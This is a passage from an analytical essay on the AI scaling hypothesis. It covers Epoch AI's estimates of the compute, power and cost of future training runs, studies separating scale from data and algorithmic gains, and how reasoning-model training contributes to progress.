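The last limit exists because a model must finish one batch of text before starting the next, and each batch passes through more layers in a larger model. This limit is too high to affect a 10,000-fold scale-up. Epoch expected power to run short first and chips second, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would likely be possible by 2030.

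To estimate the power such a run would need, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,000 chips and about 27 megawatts for 4 × 10^25 operations. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. A large aluminium smelter draws around 1 gigawatt, and all American data centres drew about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

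Epoch AI's later work has mostly supported this conclusion. Epoch and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Epoch's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in compute, data, hardware, energy and investment can feasibly continue until then. It lists a loss of investor confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

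By November 2026, the largest known data centre had the computing capacity of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their theoretical speed at 16-bit precision, the data centre could complete a 100-fold run in less than six weeks, but a 10,000-fold run would take more than ten years. To finish the larger run in nine months, a developer would need the equivalent of about 21 million H100s, 14 times the data centre's capacity.

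Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a site 14 times as large would be a little over two years away. But Epoch AI says in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of its posts, that it does not expect any data centre to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

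One large site that Epoch AI tracks cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 each. At that price, 21 million H100s would cost about $1 trillion, just under 1 per cent of world output in 2026. If computing power per dollar keeps rising by 50 per cent a year, the same capacity would cost about $200 billion in 2030. The Believer's 2023 estimate was therefore about right. Developers could also use the hardware for other work after the run.

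For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The industry's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. World spending is already close to the share of output the Believer had in mind, but many companies split the money and use much of the hardware to run models rather than train them.

This division has allowed training runs to grow so fast. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers have made up the difference partly by taking a larger share of the chips and partly by training for longer, but neither can continue indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so if their share doubled every year,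 it would reach 100 per cent within about two years. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks the end of this trend could slow that growth after 2027.

The date of a 10,000-fold scale-up, to 2 × 10^29 operations, depends mostly on how fast training compute grows. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, developers would reach that level in early 2029 if compute kept growing fivefold a year, or in early 2032 if it grew only as fast as chip production.

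## Studies that separate scale from data, algorithms and later training

Since GPT-3, developers have greatly increased training compute, but they have also improved their training text, their networks and the later training that follows pretraining. All of these changes contribute to a 2026 model's advantage over GPT-3, though under the strong hypothesis, scale accounts for most of it. Several studies have tried to estimate how much each change contributed.

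### Effective compute

Researchers usually estimate how much compute an old training recipe would need to match a new one. If the old recipe needs 10^21 operations to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10^20, the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Multiplying a model's training compute by this gain gives its effective compute, so a run of 10^25 operations with the new recipe counts as 10^26.

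Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The two models took about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. Scale cannot explain that difference, although the comparison leaves out the compute of any larger model that helped produce gpt-oss-20b's training data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain from better algorithms using data on about 230 published models. They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the irreducible loss, and replaced parameters and tokens with "effective" amounts that grow by a fixed percentage each year. The growth rate that best fit the data was their estimate of algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012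 and 2023, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months.

From 2014 to 2023, that rate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain, while the compute developers actually used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in prediction to scale, depending on the models compared. The figure is 93 per cent for the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3.

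These numbers are less solid than they look. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also arrived together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. More recent estimates of the yearly gain are higher, and scale's share depends heavily on which estimate one uses. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the shares of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, are:

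| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Share due to scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 61% |
| Epoch AI's best guess in 2026 | 10-fold | 41% |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 28% |

Epoch AI's guess includes post-training and has an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The highest figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the model that needed the least compute to reach each level of ability. Such models often learn from the output of larger ones, so the figure probably exaggerates how fast the best models improve at a fixed amount of compute.

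### Better text and better networks

Ho and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two effects by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a training recipe and a text collection that were public at the time, then trained small models with combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The earliest collection has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest is far larger, and its makers used a trained classifier to select the most useful pages.

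Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss would have been misleading for models trained on different text. At 10^19 operations, six years of better text helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so a new recipe helped even without new text.

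Together, the gains come to about 44-fold, a little less than a doubling each year. Over the same six years, training compute grew about 250,000-fold from GPT-2 to Grok 4. If the 44-fold gain also held for the largest models, scale would account for roughly three-quarters of the growth in effective compute from pretraining.

That is a big assumption, because 10^19 operations is one two-hundredth of what GPT-2 used and one two-millionth of what GPT-4 used. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models. Poor text wastes a small network's limited capacity, while a large network can absorb far more text. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that developers of large models would have to repeat it dozens of times. The benchmarks may also overstate the quality of the newer collections, if their makers chose pages that help with this kind of question.

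The figure for recipes may be too low for a different reason. Much research on networks prevents large training runs from failing, for example when the updates to the weights grow out of control or the chips run out of memory. Such an improvement saves hardly any compute in a run of 10^19 operations, but a run a million times larger might be impossible without it.

Better text doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. Filtering web pages requires no new architecture, so it is compatible with the method claim. But filtering takes skilled work, and making a network larger does not improve its training text.

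### Gains that grow with scale

Some algorithmic improvements save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that such improvements account for most of the algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues measured.

They first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer. Most changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results would have given a factor of 21.7, so studies that test improvements one by one can overstate the total.

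Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The newer improvements to the transformer itself showed no such growth. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives these estimates:

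| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All other improvements | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

At 10^16 operations, the total would be only about 20.

The gap widens because the two architectures have different exponents. Suppose, for illustration, that reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.10 for transformers and −0.08 for LSTMs. An LSTM then needs 100,000 times as much compute to improve as much as a transformer does with 10,000 times as much, so the transformer's compute advantage grows tenfold. Baidu's researchers found in 2017 that architecture barely changed the exponent, but for language they compared only recurrent networks. If Gundlach's team is right, Gwern's view that recurrent networks would have worked with enough compute matters much less in practice,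 because the compute needed soon becomes unaffordable.

When the gain from an algorithm depends on scale, it is unclear how much of the improvement to credit to each. Suppose that 100 times the compute raises a score by two points with the old recipe, that the new recipe raises it by one point at the old compute, and that both together raise it by six. Three of those six points appear only when both change. Ho and colleagues divide such gains by averaging each change's contribution over the two possible orders of making the changes, which here would give 3.5 points to scale and 2.5 to the recipe. This is a reasonable convention, but a different one would give different shares.

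Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how the same problem arises inside a company. The company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new recipe seems about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tests the new recipe at the old budget of 10^25, it may find that the recipe is only 2.5 times as efficient. The rest of the apparent algorithmic progress came from the larger run.

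Estimates of efficiency gains also depend on the baseline. Many recent transformers use a mixture of experts, which passes each token through only part of the network. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, as developers train such models with more compute, their efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. An apparently steady flow of new ideas could therefore be one idea, the 2017 transformer, whose benefit grows with compute.

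The evidence for this is thin, because all the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations and the estimates extend about five orders of magnitude beyond them. The version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* listed by ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the total as 6,930, about twice the current figure. Gundlach's team also ran no experiments on training text. Epoch AI thinks better text and scale-dependent algorithms both contributed, and that better text is the more likely explanation for the gains of 2025, when training compute grew little.

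If the estimates are roughly right, they fit Gwern's account of how progress happens. By far the largest gain came from a scalable architecture that researchers already had before GPT-3, and later changes to it helped much less than making it larger. But the estimates also show how much a new architecture can help, and supporters of the weak hypothesis hope for another such gain. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A better architecture than the transformer might therefore look unremarkable in small experiments. The finding also fits the weak hypothesis, in which compute is partly a tool for finding algorithms.

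### How reasoning models are trained

These experiments do not cover the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models such as o1, o3 and GPT-5. The basic procedure, which AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes, starts with an existing language model and has four steps:

1. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming task.
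2. The model writes out a chain of thought and an answer, usually many times.
3. The program marks each answer.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful chains of thought more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Developers also train models on good worked solutions. They can produce these by running their best model a thousand times on a problem and keeping the solutions that reach the most common answer. They can then train a smaller model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation.

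As Patel's Believer points out, reinforcement learning needs some successes to start with. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will include a correct answer only 6 per cent of the time, and the other batches will give it no correct answer to learn from. If it solves the problem once in 20 attempts, 96 per cent of batches will include one. Supporters of scaling therefore say the method works only on a strong base model. Epoch AI considers it plausible that reasoning training would have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2 and became valuable only at about the scale of GPT-4. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but the arithmetic makes it believable.

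### What training and longer answers each contribute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain of o1. It fits a curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their pretraining compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, it would need about nine times as much as GPT-4o used. Across three tests and several models, the central estimate is a gain of about tenfold, although the extra training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute. Estimates for single tests and models range from no gain to 100-fold.

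Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on about nine-tenths of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined. Their advantage was largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They did hardly any better in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken.

Reasoning models also write much longer answers, so part of the gain comes from using more compute for each answer. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with added reasoning training. It attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking.

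In October 2025, Toby Ord used the same data and reached a different answer. Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so Epoch AI's comparison counts some of the benefit of longer answers as a benefit of training. Ord estimated how Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises with the length of its answers, then measured how far the older model's score fell below that trend.

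| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME, a mathematics competition | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's method is better at separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers, but the share of the gains it assigns to each is easy to misread. The older model could not make good use of answers 30 times as long, and reinforcement learning trained the newer one to do so. The training therefore made the gains from length possible, just as the transformer made some of the gains from scale possible.

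In a second analysis, Ord compared how much compute different ways of improving a model require. OpenAI's graphs for o1 and o3 suggest that raising a score on the AIME from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 100 times as much inference compute per question or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Using other estimates of how inference compares with pretraining, he calculated that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to match the gain from one GPT generation, which is a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute.

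Developers could accept such poor returns at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning. Raising its compute from 1 to 10 per cent of the pretraining compute increases the total by only 9 per cent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached about that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would soon stop providing gains for little extra compute, and that progress from added compute would slow.

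His estimates are rough because OpenAI's graphs show no numbers on the compute axis and the comparison depends on one mathematics competition. A better learning algorithm could also improve the returns. The Epoch index has risen considerably since he wrote and had not shown the slowdown by late 2026. His estimate for reinforcement learning could still be right, because OpenAI's pretraining also improved sharply that year.

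### GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model that used less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and that OpenAI probably used a smaller model. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining to continue that pattern. Before its release, AI Futures Project expected total training compute of about that size, and thought that GPT-5 would probably be GPT-4.5 or a similarly large model with reasoning training added.

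In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer using older methods might spend about $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, it could reach the same performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but experiments on large models are slow and expensive, suitable problems take time to write, and competitors were gaining ground.

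The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may have taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A supporter of scaling can fairly say that progress still depended on compute, but the final network was probably not the largest OpenAI had trained.

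GPT-5 was nevertheless a large advance on GPT-4. Epoch AI compares models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. That length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute.

Much of the progress from 2023 to 2025 came from later training and longer answers, which helps to explain why Epoch's index rose over that period while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the index began to rise almost twice as fast at roughly the time reasoning models appeared.

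In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this period to be short. It reasoned that developers were increasing reinforcement learning so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and that further growth would then require larger runs overall. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-6 Astra used, so nobody outside the company can check the prediction.

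### Do reasoning models support the hypothesis?

Reasoning models have not changed Amodei's view of scaling. In a February 2026 conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel pointed out that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pretraining, and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei replied that he still held the same hypothesis as in 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was not specifically about language models. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he still names the same seven things as important, including compute, data, and the data's quality and distribution.

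On this view, reinforcement learning and long answers are two more ways to apply compute to a transformer. Supporters can add that Gwern predicted the change in 2022, writing that models would gain from reasoning in writing and learning from their own best answers. The weakness of Amodei's version is that almost any improvement fits it. If better data counts as scaling, the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han found supports the hypothesis, even though it came from choosing text more carefully.

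Sceptics answer that larger pretraining runs were supposed to be enough, and that researchers had to add a method when the gains became disappointing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that cannot really be expressed as greater efficiency. If that is right, o1 could do things that no affordable version of GPT-4o could have done, so it did more than save the compute needed to train a larger one. Epoch AI partly concedes this point, noting that when a gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run may be impossible because there is not enough text.

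In a rough comparison, o1 was better than GPT-4.5 at most problems that require reasoning. The two models should have been about equally good if reasoning training were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining on every task. More pretraining was therefore a poor substitute for reinforcement learning on the tasks where reasoning helps most, though a still larger base model might have caught up.

The sceptics' reading therefore counts against a strong scaling hypothesis limited to pretraining but does not refute it, because nobody has trained a base model large enough to test it conclusively. The proponents' reading supports Gwern's broader wording.

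How far reasoning models support the weak hypothesis depends on what counts as an invention. Reinforcement learning is decades old and the networks are still transformers, so neither is the kind of missing component that Gwern thought DeepMind was looking for. But supporters of the hypothesis can point out that researchers took several years to make reinforcement learning work on language models, and that this success did not follow from adding compute.
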